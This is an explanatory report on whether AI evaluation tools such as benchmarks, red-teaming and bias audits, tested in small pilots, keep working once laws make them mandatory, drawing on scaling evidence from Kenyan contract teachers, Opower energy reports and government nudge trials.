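# Whether AI evaluation tools validated in small pilots hold up when their use becomes mandatory

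## What a pilot of an AI evaluation shows and what a mandate changes

An AI evaluation tool is a procedure for finding out what an artificial intelligence system does, or how well its developer manages the risks. Researchers usually test these tools in pilots, which are small trials run by the people who designed the method, mostly with volunteers. Some governments now impose mandates, which are legal duties to carry out or undergo an evaluation. A tool that did well in a pilot may not do well under a mandate. Economists who study social programmes have met this problem many times. They call the usual outcome "voltage drop", meaning that an idea delivers less for its cost once a government extends it from a small group to a large one.

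Four kinds of tool matter most here. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The American bar exam, for example, has been used as a benchmark for legal reasoning. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail or cause harm, so that the developer can fix the flaws. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a pilot in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 51 red teamers and 19 field testers work on seven AI applications. One scenario tested whether an application would reveal television spoilers, a harmless substitute for privileged information. A bias audit compares how an automated tool treats demographic groups. In hiring, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate,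 so if a program passes 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75. In a third-party audit, an organisation that neither develops nor uses the system evaluates it, as when an outside firm checks whether a developer has followed its own published safety procedures.

New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since July 2023. From January 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to hire an independent auditor every year. The European Union's AI Act also contains evaluation duties, and the EU's AI Office gained full enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. However, a July amendment postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

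### Two senses of "it works"

When people say an evaluation tool worked in a pilot, they may mean that it detects real flaws. That claim depends on three quantities: sensitivity, the share of real flaws the evaluation catches; the false-alarm rate, the share of sound systems it wrongly flags; and agreement, how often two evaluators reach the same verdict on the same system. A pilot can measure all three fairly quickly, for instance by planting known flaws in a few systems and counting how many the testers find.

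Some hiring software gives each candidate a score instead of a pass or fail. To check such software for bias, New York's rules require comparing the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this comparison cannot reliably detect bias, because it ignores how the groups differ elsewhere in the range. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women scored above the median, but men took all of the top twenty places, the measure would show perfect equality, yet an employer who interviewed only the top twenty would see no women. Filippi and colleagues used theoretical examples, which show that the measure can miss bias but not how often it does so with real software.

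Evaluators in the NIST pilot also disagreed about how risky the same application was. For one application, field testers put the risk at 5.00 out of 10 and expert annotators put it at 3.58. For another, the annotators gave the higher score, 3.52 against the red teamers' 2.24. NIST's report treats the divergence as a strength of using several methods, since each group noticed things the other missed. That is fair for a research exercise, but less reassuring for a legal regime in which one auditor's verdict may settle whether a company has complied. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that New York's rules also leave the auditor to decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

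The other sense of "it works" is that using the tool makes AI systems safer or fairer. Testing this causal claim requires comparing systems that underwent the evaluation with similar systems that did not. Ho and colleagues classify benchmarking, red-teaming, impact assessments and auditing by what each can measure, and under "causal effect" they enter "No" for all four. They mean the effect of the AI system, since a benchmark can measure how accurately a model diagnoses but not whether misdiagnoses fall once doctors start using it. The effect of the evaluation itself is even less direct. An audit protects people only if the auditor finds the flaw, the developer acts on the finding, and the repair holds up in use. If each step succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the audit removes about half of the flaws, but a pilot that tested only detection would measure just the first step.

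Pilots tend to stop at detection because it gives results within days or weeks, while repairs and harms take months to show. Seven applications are also too few for a comparison between evaluated and unevaluated ones to show much. Volunteers may well intend to fix whatever the testers find, so even a pilot that tracked repairs would provide little evidence about a firm that joined only because the law required it.

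### Four reasons good pilots disappoint

Between 50 and 90 per cent of programmes suffer a voltage drop, according to ANU's *Making evidence scalable from the start can prevent policy 'voltage drops'*, a summary of a 2024 paper by the economist John List. That range is too wide to predict what will happen in any particular case, so the causes matter more than the average. Four causes recur in the cases that follow.

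Implementer quality means the skill, resources and motives of the people who carry out a programme or evaluation. University pilots can draw on graduate students who, in the words of three economists who have studied the problem, are "highly intelligent, highly obedient, and fundamentally believe in the mission". A national programme has to hire from the ordinary labour market. In AI, a red-teaming method may find far less when a contractor applies it by working through a checklist than when its inventors applied it.

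A pilot's participants, like its staff, differ from those under a mandate. Site selection bias occurs when the places that join a trial respond differently from those that come later. Early studies found that fortified salt reduced anaemia, but a later one found no effect, probably because the early studies had sought out adolescent women and the later one covered a broader population. Similarly, a developer who volunteers for an outside audit probably has a safety team ready to act on the findings, while one who must be compelled may have none. Some vendors would never join a pilot. Ho and colleagues report that an AI start-up offered a law school a licence whose terms prohibited any "test or review" of the product. The parties removed the clause only after last-minute negotiations.

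A general equilibrium effect is a change in prices, wages, supply or politics that appears only when a programme is large. Omar Al-Ubaydli and List give an example in *Will It Scale?*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology. In a small experiment in Seattle, Uber customers who received a five-dollar coupon took more rides, and the extra earnings covered the discount. When the company offered coupons to a larger group, there were not enough drivers, so fares and waiting times rose and demand fell overall. AI auditors are also scarce, so if every frontier developer must hire one in the same year, fees will rise and firms with little experience will enter the market.

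The last mechanism is gaming, which means improving a measured result without improving what it is meant to measure. A developer can train a model on a benchmark's own questions, and the score will rise even though the underlying ability has not improved. (This also happens by accident, when test questions end up in training data.) Gaming takes effort, and few companies will bother when the result is only a line in a research report. They have more reason to do it when a bad result can block a product launch. Even a well-designed pilot is therefore unlikely to reveal gaming if its results have no consequences for the companies.

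### A model of the scaling problem

Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind (2019), in *The Science of Using Science*, put most of this into a single model. A programme has a direct effect T on each participant and a cost C, so its net effect is τ = T − C. The quantity of interest is Δ, the average net effect when the whole population takes part minus the pilot's estimate of the net effect. If Δ is negative, the programme does worse across the whole population than the pilot suggested.

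The model breaks Δ into six parts. One covers spillovers between people and the quality of administration. Two arise because pilot participants are unusual, either in how much they benefit or in how much it costs to recruit them. Another is statistical error, and the remaining two are economies or diseconomies of scale in recruiting people and in delivering the programme. These parts can be positive or negative and can cancel out, so the model does not guarantee a voltage drop. The three economists group the threats under statistical inference, the population and the situation.

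Even if each pilot's error averages out to zero, the pilot with the best result tends to overstate its effect. If twenty teams test rival ideas and a government picks the one with the largest effect, that team was probably lucky as well as good, and the bias grows with the number of competitors. Auction theorists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the most. It applies to audit methods and benchmarks as much as to reading programmes.

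People who expect to gain a lot from a programme are cheaper to recruit, so a researcher with a fixed budget will tend to select unusually responsive participants, even without intending to mislead. Journals and governments that reward large effects strengthen this tendency, while stiffer penalties for results that fail to replicate weaken it.

The situation covers how the programme runs. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues assume in their model, and support with examples, that the quality of administration falls or at best holds steady as the number of participants rises, unless organisers put in more effort per participant. Other parts of the situation can improve with size. A mandate cuts the cost of recruiting participants because they can no longer refuse. Software can make each evaluation cheaper. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection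 in AI hiring systems*, describe a program they built to streamline the bias tests that New York requires. So a tool could reach many more systems under a mandate and do more good in total, even if each audit were somewhat worse.

The model shows where problems might arise but doesn't estimate how large each one is, and its developers concede that the practical importance of most of these features is poorly understood. To apply to AI evaluation, the model would also need to include gaming. Its participants decide only whether to join and comply, and none of them tries to distort the result. The closest equivalent is resistance from officials with vested interests, which the model treats as one more factor that lowers the quality of administration.

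### How far to trust a positive result

The inference problem has an exact form, which Al-Ubaydli and colleagues take from earlier work by List with Zacharias Maniadis and Fabio Tufano. The chance that a positive result is true equals

(1 − β)π / [(1 − β)π + α(1 − π)]

Here π is the prior, the share of untested ideas of this kind that work. The significance level, α, is the chance that a useless idea produces a positive result. Finally, β is the chance that a trial misses an idea that works, so the trial's power, 1 − β, is the chance that it detects one.

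If 100 of 1,000 proposed evaluation methods would make AI systems safer (π = 0.1), and researchers test each method at the conventional α of 0.05 with power of 0.8, they will correctly identify 80 of the good methods. They will also get positive results for 45 of the 900 useless ones, so 80 of the 125 positive results, or 64 per cent, will be true. Small trials have less power. With power of 0.3, researchers will identify only 30 good methods and still get 45 false positives, so only 40 per cent of the positive results will be true.

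A power of 0.3 is close to published estimates. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, cite an estimate of about 0.35 for typical power in psychology and a median below 0.25 for one family of economics experiments. The prior, π, has less support. A critic had objected that economists hardly ever know π, and that a bad guess can make the formula more misleading than an ordinary significance test. Maniadis and colleagues granted that priors are hard to estimate and said that their own low values were meant for novel, surprising findings. Raising π to 0.5 while keeping power at 0.3 raises the chance that a positive result is true to 86 per cent. Nobody has a well-founded π for AI evaluation methods, so the 64 and 40 per cent figures illustrate how the formula behaves and should not be read as estimates for the field.

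If an independent team repeats the low-power trial and again gets a positive result, the 40 per cent rises to 80, and a second successful replication raises it to 96. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues propose that governments wait for at least 95 per cent before they act, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. The replications have to be independent, so a second pilot by the same designers with the same friendly companies would not count for much.

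The same formula applies to a single audit, where π is the share of audited systems that have a real flaw, 1 − β is the audit's sensitivity and α is its false-alarm rate. It then gives the chance that a flagged system is truly flawed. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, that chance is 46 per cent when one system in twenty is flawed, and 91 per cent when two in five are. An audit can therefore be as accurate under a mandate as it was in the pilot, yet the chance that a flag is correct can change because different companies are being audited. If volunteers' systems are flawed less often than those of the firms that stay away, which seems plausible, a flag would be more likely to be correct under the mandate.

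### Option C

List's remedy is to test for scale from the start. An ordinary trial, which he calls an A/B test, compares having no programme with running it under favourable conditions. His "Option C" adds a version run under the constraints a full-scale programme would face. In VoxDev's *Scaling policy ideas in developing countries* (2025), he gives the example of a programme that sends visitors to the homes of young children. A million households will not all get outstanding visitors, so the first experiment should include the kind of visitors the full programme would employ. For a preschool in Chicago Heights, List and his colleagues similarly recruited the sort of teachers who would normally apply to such a district. A few turned out to be outstanding, so the study tested the best case too.

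For an AI audit, Option C might divide systems into three groups. The first would get no audit. The inventors of the method would audit the second, with all the access they wanted. Ordinary audit firms would audit the third for a market fee, with only the access the law guarantees. The gap between the second and third groups would be an early estimate of the voltage drop.

This costs more than a simple pilot, and Al-Ubaydli and List acknowledge that expensive trials favour famous professors at rich institutions. Researchers also have to work out which constraints will matter at scale, and Fatchen, List and Pagnotta use AI for this in *Using AI to Generate Option C Scaling Ideas*. A harder problem for AI evaluation is that some constraints are hard to reproduce in a trial. Researchers can hire average auditors, but they cannot easily give a company the motive to deceive them that a legal penalty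 would, and they cannot create a national shortage of auditors in an experiment with thirty firms.

### Why the evidence comes from other fields

The ideal study would follow one AI evaluation tool from pilot to mandate and compare organisations under the mandate with similar ones outside it. No such study appears to exist, though there may be an obscure one. Work on New York's law, the longest-running mandate, is mostly description and criticism. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino collected audits and recorded the problems they had automating them, and Filippi and colleagues analysed the law's formulas. Neither study compared employers covered by the law with employers outside it. In Illinois, the first compulsory audits are more than a year away.

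Unlike AI, public policy has programmes that researchers tried on a small scale and governments then expanded, with results measured at both stages. The comparison is imperfect because most of those programmes provide services, whereas an evaluation is a measurement.

A service helps people directly, so even a mediocre teacher teaches the class something. An evaluation helps only through what people do with the result, and a mediocre audit can do harm by certifying a system that deserved a closer look. Patients and pupils also mostly want the service to succeed, whereas an auditee wants to pass. Gaming is therefore a central worry for evaluations but a marginal one for most services, so the record of scaled-up services probably understates the risk of gaming when evaluations are scaled up.

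Failure is also harder to see in an audit than in a reading programme, where test scores will eventually show it. When an audit stops working, more companies may pass, which is also what would happen if the audit were succeeding. Telling the two apart takes a back-check, in which someone else repeats part of the audit.

The analogy with schools may be too pessimistic in other respects. A shortage of skilled people should hurt benchmarks less than it hurts schools, because thousands of developers can run the same benchmark at little extra cost, while one teacher cannot teach thousands of classes. But AI systems change far faster than children do. Even a correctly administered benchmark can lose its value because every new model scores close to full marks.

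Since 1993, the Government Performance and Results Act has required US federal agencies to set goals, measure their results and report on them. Some agencies used the law for serious planning. Others, according to critics cited by Ho and colleagues, learned to choose goals they could be sure of meeting, and Congress's attempt in 2010 to make managers use the data changed their habits little. There was no comparison group, so the case cannot show how much compulsion reduced accuracy. It does show that the people being measured influenced the measure. This seldom happens in a trial of a teaching method, so cases of inspection and auditing bear more directly on AI than cases of teaching do, even where the teaching studies are better.

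## Contract teachers in Kenya: one programme run by a charity and by a ministry

New organisations tend to take over programmes as they grow, so if results then get worse, it is hard to tell whether the new organisation, the new places or the larger size caused the decline. In Kenya, economists isolated the effect of the organisation by offering teachers in comparable primary schools the same contract and choosing at random whether a charity or the Ministry of Education would run the programme. Test scores rose in the charity's schools but, on the main estimate, did not rise in the ministry's.

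The programme paid for contract teachers, extra teachers hired on short fixed-term contracts at well below civil-service pay. They make classes smaller and may also work harder, because a school can let a bad teacher go.

### The trials that recommended contract teachers

Kenya abolished primary school fees in 2003. Enrolment rose by nearly 30 per cent, and parents' committees lost the money they had used to hire extra staff. The state had frozen hiring, so trained teachers waited for jobs while first-grade classes in parts of western Kenya averaged more than 80 pupils.

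*School governance, teacher incentives, and pupil–teacher ratios* (Duflo, Dupas and Kremer, 2015) reports a trial in Kenya in which the charity International Child Support paid 70 schools to hire one extra teacher each, on contract, at about a quarter of a civil servant's salary. The charity's staff divided first-grade pupils at random between the contract teacher and the existing teachers, so both groups were in classes of about 44 instead of 82. After five terms of the basic programme, the contract teachers' pupils scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than pupils in comparison schools, a gain that would lift a pupil from the middle of the ranking to about the 60th percentile. Pupils who stayed with civil-service teachers gained only 0.04, which could easily be chance, so smaller classes alone seem to have achieved little.

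Even this successful programme had problems. On surprise visits, civil-service teachers in the basic programme were 16 percentage points less likely to be teaching than those in comparison schools. About a third of the new posts went to relatives of teachers already at the school. A 90-minute training session for school committees seemed to halve both problems, although the drop in hiring relatives was not statistically significant. A year after the programme ended, the gains in test scores had faded.

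Scores also rose in two Indian trials. Young women hired by a charity as tutors in cities raised them by 0.28 standard deviations, and contract teachers across the state of Andhra Pradesh raised them by about 0.15 in mathematics and 0.13 in language. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2013) cite these results in *Scaling-up What Works*, an early draft of their Kenyan study, but doubt that a government would achieve the same gains. Researchers look for partners who are competent and willing to follow a plan, and the organisation that later takes over may lack both qualities.

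### One contract, two organisations

The final version of the study, *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018), reports a trial that ran from June 2010 to October 2011 in 192 public schools with crowded classes across all eight provinces. The researchers sorted the schools into 64 groups of three with similar scores, staffing and class sizes. In each group, one school got no extra teacher, another got one through the government, and the third got one through World Vision Kenya, the local affiliate of an international charity. World Vision had no particular expertise in running school programmes and usually worked with communities and households.

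The rules and timetable were the same in both programmes. Every contract teacher needed a teaching certificate, and the school's management committee judged whether the teacher's work was satisfactory. The same team tested pupils in all three groups.

After adjustment for each school's scores before the trial, the charity's teachers raised results by 0.18 standard deviations and the ministry's by 0.02. The charity's figure is broadly in line with the earlier trials, so the programme still worked in new provinces, but apparently not when a new organisation ran it.

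The gap is less certain than those two numbers suggest. Without the adjustment, the gains were almost the same, at 0.15 and 0.12. The ministry's schools happened to start ahead, so similar final scores meant their pupils had made less progress. Bold and colleagues checked for tampering and faults in the tests, found no serious problem and treated the uneven start as bad luck. Adjusting for it is standard practice, and they got similar results from other methods. However, the adjusted gap of 0.16 has a margin of error of about 0.19 either way, and the ministry's own result is compatible with anything from a modest loss to a gain as large as the charity's. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that the ministry did worse, but it does not establish that the ministry's teachers achieved nothing.

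### Why the results differed

Observable differences between the teachers hired by the ministry and those hired by the charity explain little of the gap in results. The ministry's recruits were better educated (20 per cent had post-secondary education, against 2 per cent of the charity's) and more likely to be friends or relatives of staff or committee members (67 per cent against 37), but neither difference was associated with smaller gains in test scores. The charity may have attracted more enthusiastic teachers, though enthusiasm is hard to measure.

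Nearly nine in ten schools in each programme hired a contract teacher at some point. The ministry's schools had one for an average of 11.6 of the 17 months and the charity's for 13.0, a difference too small to explain much of the gap in results between the two programmes.

Administration is a more likely explanation for the gap in results. The ministry paid its teachers about three months late on average, and the charity about two. Schools with longer delays made smaller gains, and if the relationship is causal, the extra month would explain about a third of the gap. The ministry's schools were also less likely to receive a monitoring visit (85 per cent did, compared with 96 per cent of the charity's). On surprise visits, contract teachers were present 63 per cent of the time in the ministry's schools and 73 per cent in the charity's. J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up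 on Student Learning*, a summary from a research centre that promotes randomised trials, treats all of these as likely contributors. But only late pay had a statistically significant link with test scores, and the difference in attendance could be due to chance.

The explanation most relevant to scaling is political. In October 2010, four months after the trial began, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs at union wages for them, went to court and called a strike. In September 2011 the government gave in and made all 18,000 permanent. The agreement did not cover the teachers in the experiment, but those in the ministry's programme could reasonably have expected permanent jobs too, in which case the threat of losing their contracts for bad work would not have motivated them.

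Several findings fit this account. In interviews after the trial, 38 per cent of the ministry's teachers said the union had represented their interests, compared with 15 per cent of the charity's, although the two groups had been about equally active in the union. Pupils improved less if their teacher felt represented. In the ministry's programme, but not the charity's, gains were also smaller where the teacher had contact with the union or worked in the same school as one of the 18,000. Bold and colleagues estimate that the political backlash accounts for roughly half the gap.

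That estimate is tentative. It comes from interviews with 111 teachers, and the key relationships are significant only at the loosest conventional level. The union's visits were not randomly assigned, so it may have gone to schools that were already doing badly. The evidence that teachers doubted their contracts would end is also indirect, because it rests on how they felt about the union. In a footnote, the economists mention another explanation, suggested by a referee, that people may resent low pay more when the same government pays the colleague next door much better. Some evidence supports both late wages and the union's campaign as causes, but the data cannot show how much each contributed.

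### The version Kenya adopted

The trial was supposed to help design the national programme. Besides comparing the two organisations, the researchers varied the pay, the training of school committees and who did the hiring. Of the 128 schools with a contract teacher, 96 offered 67 dollars a month and 32 offered 121. Half the committees received training in supervising the teacher. In half the schools the committee recruited and paid the teacher, and in the rest officials of the ministry or the charity did.

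Higher pay combined with training gave the largest gains, about 0.4 standard deviations across both organisations. The ministry's best version added central hiring and reached 0.53 standard deviations, so the ministry could apparently run a successful programme with the right pay, training and hiring arrangements.

The government hired the 18,000 contract teachers a year before the final tests, under political pressure from outside the Ministry of Education. It offered slightly more than the trial's higher wage, on two-year contracts that schools could not renew, and left out the training. The national programme therefore lacked both the reward for good work and the local supervision that seemed to matter most. No one measured what these teachers achieved, so the experiment compares two organisations running trials of equal size, one of them during a national dispute, rather than a small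 programme with a large one.

The results for particular designs should be treated with a lot of caution. The ministry's best version was used in only four schools. Another four used the design closest to the national programme, with higher pay, central hiring and no training. The estimated effect in those four schools is a loss of 0.25 standard deviations after adjusting for earlier scores and a gain of 0.36 without the adjustment. Because the estimate changes sign, it cannot show that the national programme failed. The government's decision to go ahead before the results came in is on record and does not depend on these small groups.

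### Hoffmann's criticism

Bold and colleagues describe the union's campaign as a reaction by groups whose "rents", meaning income above what the market would pay, were under threat. Hoffmann (2019), in *When are experiments corrupt?*, objects that they assumed this motive without testing it. The union said it was acting for the new teachers. Hoffmann calculates that a couple with three children, both teaching at the trial's lower wage, would have fallen just below the World Bank's poverty line. Parents' associations joined the protests, and a court held that hiring some teachers on worse terms for the same work violated the constitution. Bold and colleagues mention the lawsuit but not the ruling or the parents' involvement. Hoffmann's source for both is an international federation of teachers' unions, which is not neutral either.

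This objection to the interpretation is serious because, if the contracts were unlawful, the government could not have run the programme at full scale as planned, however well it paid and supervised the teachers. Opposition can obstruct a good policy, but it can also be a sign that a policy is bad. Similarly, an AI developer that resists an audit may have something to hide, or may have noticed that the audit measures the wrong thing, and the people running a pilot should try to find out which.

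The objection does not affect the test scores, and other parts of the critique are weaker. All 192 schools were public, but Hoffmann describes the charity's half of the experiment as taking place in schools that World Vision ran, and bases an argument about private and public education on this. Hoffmann also points out that Britain's Department for International Development, which paid for the study and whose chief economist helped to conceive it, was promoting private schooling at the time. That is a reason to read the conclusions carefully, but Hoffmann concedes that it remains unclear how such interests might have shaped the experiment.

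### Beyond one ministry and one charity

Evidence from one ministry, one charity and one union cannot support a general rule about governments. The economist Eva Vivalt made a broader comparison, using 15,024 estimates from 635 papers on 20 kinds of development programme, according to Wiblin and Harris (2018) in *Eva Vivalt's research suggests social science findings don't generalize*. In *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, Vivalt (2020) found that programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even among studies of similar size. The World Bank's Development Impact blog calls this pattern worrisome when a small project is meant to predict what a government would achieve.

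Vivalt's data cover far more programmes than the Kenyan trial but are weaker evidence of whether government delivery itself reduces a programme's effect. Governments may take on harder places or different versions of a programme, and controlling for sample size does not remove that problem. The Kenyan trial avoided it by assigning the charity or the ministry by lot. Both sources found smaller effects when governments ran the programme, but neither can be used to calculate how much smaller the effect would be for a different programme.

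Bold and colleagues regard Kenya's national deworming campaign, which grew out of a well-known trial, as a successful scale-up by government. They suggest that a contract teacher programme is especially likely to lose its effect when a government takes over, because it depends on what people expect to happen to them, and that providing textbooks or school buildings would be less affected. By the same reasoning, a benchmark that anyone can run on a fixed copy of a model should depend less on who is in charge than an audit that relies on staff answering questions candidly.

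### A similar test for AI evaluations

A trial of AI evaluation tools could copy the Kenyan design, and the comparison would be easier because two teams can examine the same AI system. The economists in Kenya needed separate schools, since the same children cannot spend the same year under two programmes, and then had to correct for an uneven start. An audit trial modelled on List's Option C would give a method's designers and ordinary evaluators separate groups of systems, but both could instead assess the same ten, for example, without seeing each other's findings. Late wages may have done some of the damage in Kenya, though the evidence is a correlation, so the test should include ordinary deadlines as well as the market fee and the limited access.

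Suppose the organisers plant 40 flaws in the ten systems, and the designers find 32 while the ordinary evaluators find 20. Sensitivity has fallen from 80 to 50 per cent, and the difficulty of the systems can't explain the drop because both teams had the same flaws to find. The organisers should also count false alarms, since a team could find more flaws just by flagging everything. They would need at least two teams of each kind, because even skilled red teams disagree.

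This would measure the loss from changing the evaluators, but not the other effect seen in Kenya, where people responded to what they thought a contract would lead to. To capture some of that effect, the organisers could send a regulator the reports on five randomly chosen systems and tell the developers of those systems in advance. If the ordinary evaluators then found fewer of the planted flaws in those five than in the rest, the developers had probably become less helpful because a regulator would see the results. With five systems in each group, though, only a large difference would be detectable.

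## Home energy reports: why the first sites overstate later results

In the Kenyan trial, different organisations ran the programme in comparable schools. In an American energy-saving scheme, by contrast, one company sent much the same letter to households all over the country. The letters reduced electricity use at every site, but by less at later sites than the first results had led people to expect.

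The company Opower worked with electricity utilities to post "home energy reports" to their customers. Each two-page report had a bar chart comparing the household's electricity use with that of its 100 nearest neighbours in similar-sized homes, followed by tips for using less. Opower could easily leave some households off the mailing list at random, so nearly every launch was also a randomised trial. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) analysed 111 of these trials, which covered 8.6 million households and 58 utilities. Economists can rarely study the same programme at more than a handful of sites.

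### Predicting 101 sites from the first ten

Using trial results to predict results elsewhere assumes that the trial sites are as good as randomly chosen, given what researchers know about them. Economists call this external unconfoundedness. Let τ be the saving a household would make if it received the letters, let X be its observed characteristics, and let D equal 1 at trial sites and 0 at later sites. Among households with the same X, τ must be independent of D.

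With only one trial site, the new site would have to respond exactly as the old one did, which is seldom plausible. With many trial sites, the two groups need to match only on average:

E[τₛ(x) | Dₛ = 1] = E[τₛ(x) | Dₛ = 0]

Here τₛ(x) is the average saving at site s among households with characteristics x. Individual sites can differ as long as the differences cancel out, which is why repeating a trial at several sites is valuable. The differences will not cancel out if the programme works best at the sites that join early.

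Allcott tested this by using detailed data on 508,000 households at the first ten sites, spread around the country, to forecast the average saving at the next 101 sites in two ways. Allcott first adjusted the early average, 1.67 per cent, for measured differences between early and later households. This raised the forecast to 1.92 per cent, because more of the later homes had electric heating, and such homes had saved more in the early trials. Allcott then gave more weight to early households that resembled the later ones, which produced a forecast of 1.66 per cent. The later sites saved an average of 1.26 per cent.

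The forecasts were therefore too high by 0.66 and 0.41 percentage points. In a national programme, errors of that size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million. Press coverage had been more optimistic still, crediting Opower with savings of around 2 per cent. The statistical adjustments didn't help much. One made the forecast worse than the plain early average, and the forecasts for individual sites did not correlate with those sites' later savings.

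Ten successful trials left little doubt that the letters worked, and that conclusion was right. The replication rule proposed by Al-Ubaydli and colleagues protects against believing in a useless programme, but the estimated effect will still be too large if every replication takes place at a favourable site. Checking the trials more carefully would not reveal this problem. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) explains that each trial correctly measures the effect at its own site, and that the error arises because those sites differ from the rest.

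### Why the early sites saved more

Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were more likely to sign up early, and their customers responded more strongly to the letters. Average neighbourhood income was about $74,000 at the first ten sites, compared with $59,000 at the later ones.

Utilities also tended to start with their heaviest users, who have more electricity to save and compare less favourably with their neighbours. When a utility extended the programme to another group of customers, the new group saved on average 0.09 percentage points less than the previous one. Differences in electricity use account for about a third of that drop.

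Ownership mattered too. Investor-owned utilities usually have little reason to help their customers buy less electricity, and many waited until other utilities had shown that the letters worked or until state conservation rules became stricter. Once they joined, their savings were about half a percentage point smaller than those of co-operatives and other non-profit utilities. Allcott suggests that customers may trust investor-owned utilities less, since these utilities score lower in satisfaction surveys.

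Nobody had to mislead anyone for the early results to overstate later ones. Starting with heavy users makes sense when money is limited. Opower's founders approached between 50 and 100 utilities to sign the first ten, and neither they nor the utilities knew where the letters would work best. Measured differences between utilities explain just under a third of the decline from earlier to later sites. Changes over time, such as the spread of efficient light bulbs, could account for part of the rest.

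A study that predates Opower's programmes fits the pattern. Psychologists left messages on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb, comparing each household's energy use with its neighbours'. The effects were three to six times as large as those at Opower's first ten sites. The choice of suburb can't explain all of the difference, because the researchers delivered their messages by hand, and a small study can overstate an effect by luck.

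Selection can also make early results understate later ones. Large utilities were more likely to join, but their savings seem to have been slightly smaller, perhaps because city dwellers are less likely to know the neighbours they are compared with. By 2013 investor-owned utilities made up 74 per cent of Opower's partners and 15 per cent of other utilities, which lowered the average saving. On balance, the 111 sites were still unusually favourable. Multiplying their average saving by the nation's electricity bill gives 1.80 billion dollars a year, while a forecast that accounts for the kinds of utility that had not yet joined gives 1.45 billion.

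In medicine this kind of selection can be dangerous. Allcott describes two large trials in the 1990s that tested an operation on hardened arteries in the neck and accepted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. After the trials found the operation effective, its use nearly doubled. Death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, and some of their patients might have done better on drugs.

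Replacing Opower's randomised trials with cheaper evidence from more typical places would have made the estimates less accurate. At the first ten sites, a simple comparison of electricity use before and after the letters gave a saving of 2.92 per cent, while the trials showed 1.67 per cent. Allcott found that a randomised trial somewhere else was a better guide to a site than a before-and-after comparison at the site itself.

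Choosing trial sites at random gives a better estimate of the overall average than using the first sites to join. Allcott found this when he compared equal numbers of sites from the 111, even when those numbers were fairly small. *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem* (2024) describes random selection as the ideal for many experimenters, though it develops a method for choosing sites deliberately. In practice, sites often refuse. The organisers of a national evaluation of American job training in the 1980s hoped to select centres at random, but only 16 of the 200 they approached agreed.

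### Results that never reached a journal

Opower's early results were accurate for the sites where they were measured. In other cases, the early results are too high because researchers and journals publish only the successes. The programme then appears less effective when a government adopts it, even if its effect has not changed.

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) measured this for nudges, small changes in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a reminder or a simpler letter. In 26 trials from academic journals, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what the organisers wanted by 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials run by two American government "nudge units", which had kept a record of every trial, including those that found nothing, the average was 1.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication explains about 70 per cent of the gap,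 or roughly five of the seven points. If so, most of the gap does not reflect nudges working less well in government.

Small trials make the problem much worse. In the study's 2020 draft, DellaVigna and Linos report that the median nudge in the journals went to 484 people and the median government nudge to 10,006. The typical journal trial could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more, so an estimate had to reach about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 1.4 points, any such trial that found a significant benefit would overstate it at least threefold. There were also signs that weaker results had gone unpublished. The strongest result narrowly reached significance in nine papers and narrowly missed it in two.

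Most of the remaining gap comes from differences between the nudges. Academics more often approached people in person, while the government units mostly sent letters and emails. Academic involvement did not seem to matter much. The unit that worked without academics had an average effect of 1.7 points, and trials with university staff at the other unit averaged 1.0. In Kenya the choice of organisation apparently did matter, but posting a letter is harder to administer badly than employing a teacher.

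In *Meaningless Means #2*, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2022) criticised the 8.7-point average because its three largest effects came from one experiment on organic bananas in a Swedish supermarket. The experiment compared shoppers who heard a message with the previous week's sales instead of with a randomised control group. DellaVigna and Linos then rechecked the largest effects and dropped the faulty studies, which reduced the average to 6.4 points, still far above 1.4. Simonsohn and colleagues also doubt that averaging studies of bananas and "no junk mail" stickers means anything, and the average is a poor guide to any particular nudge.

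The 70 per cent figure is less certain than the gap itself. In the 2020 draft, DellaVigna and Linos concluded that publication bias could account for the whole difference. Any such estimate depends on assumptions about unpublished results. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) illustrates this with a different collection of nudge studies, whose average effect was 0.43 standard deviations. Two research teams corrected that average for publication bias and arrived at roughly zero. Their methods assumed that true effects were spread evenly on both sides of the average, so the teams inferred that many unpublished nudges had backfired. The same data would also fit if most nudges help a little and a few help a lot.

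*Scaling Nudges* (Saccardo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation for the gap between academic and government results, based partly on 123 trials. Nudges had the largest effects in groups where around 30 per cent of people would have acted anyway, smaller effects in reluctant groups, and the smallest in groups that were already keen. Trials also reported larger effects when they measured a narrow outcome. In one experiment, text reminders from a Californian hospital system raised vaccinations at its own clinics by 2.8 percentage points within four weeks. Vaccinations anywhere in the state rose by only 1.0 point, and after eight weeks that increase had almost vanished. Many of the additional patients vaccinated at the clinics would otherwise have been vaccinated elsewhere or a little later.

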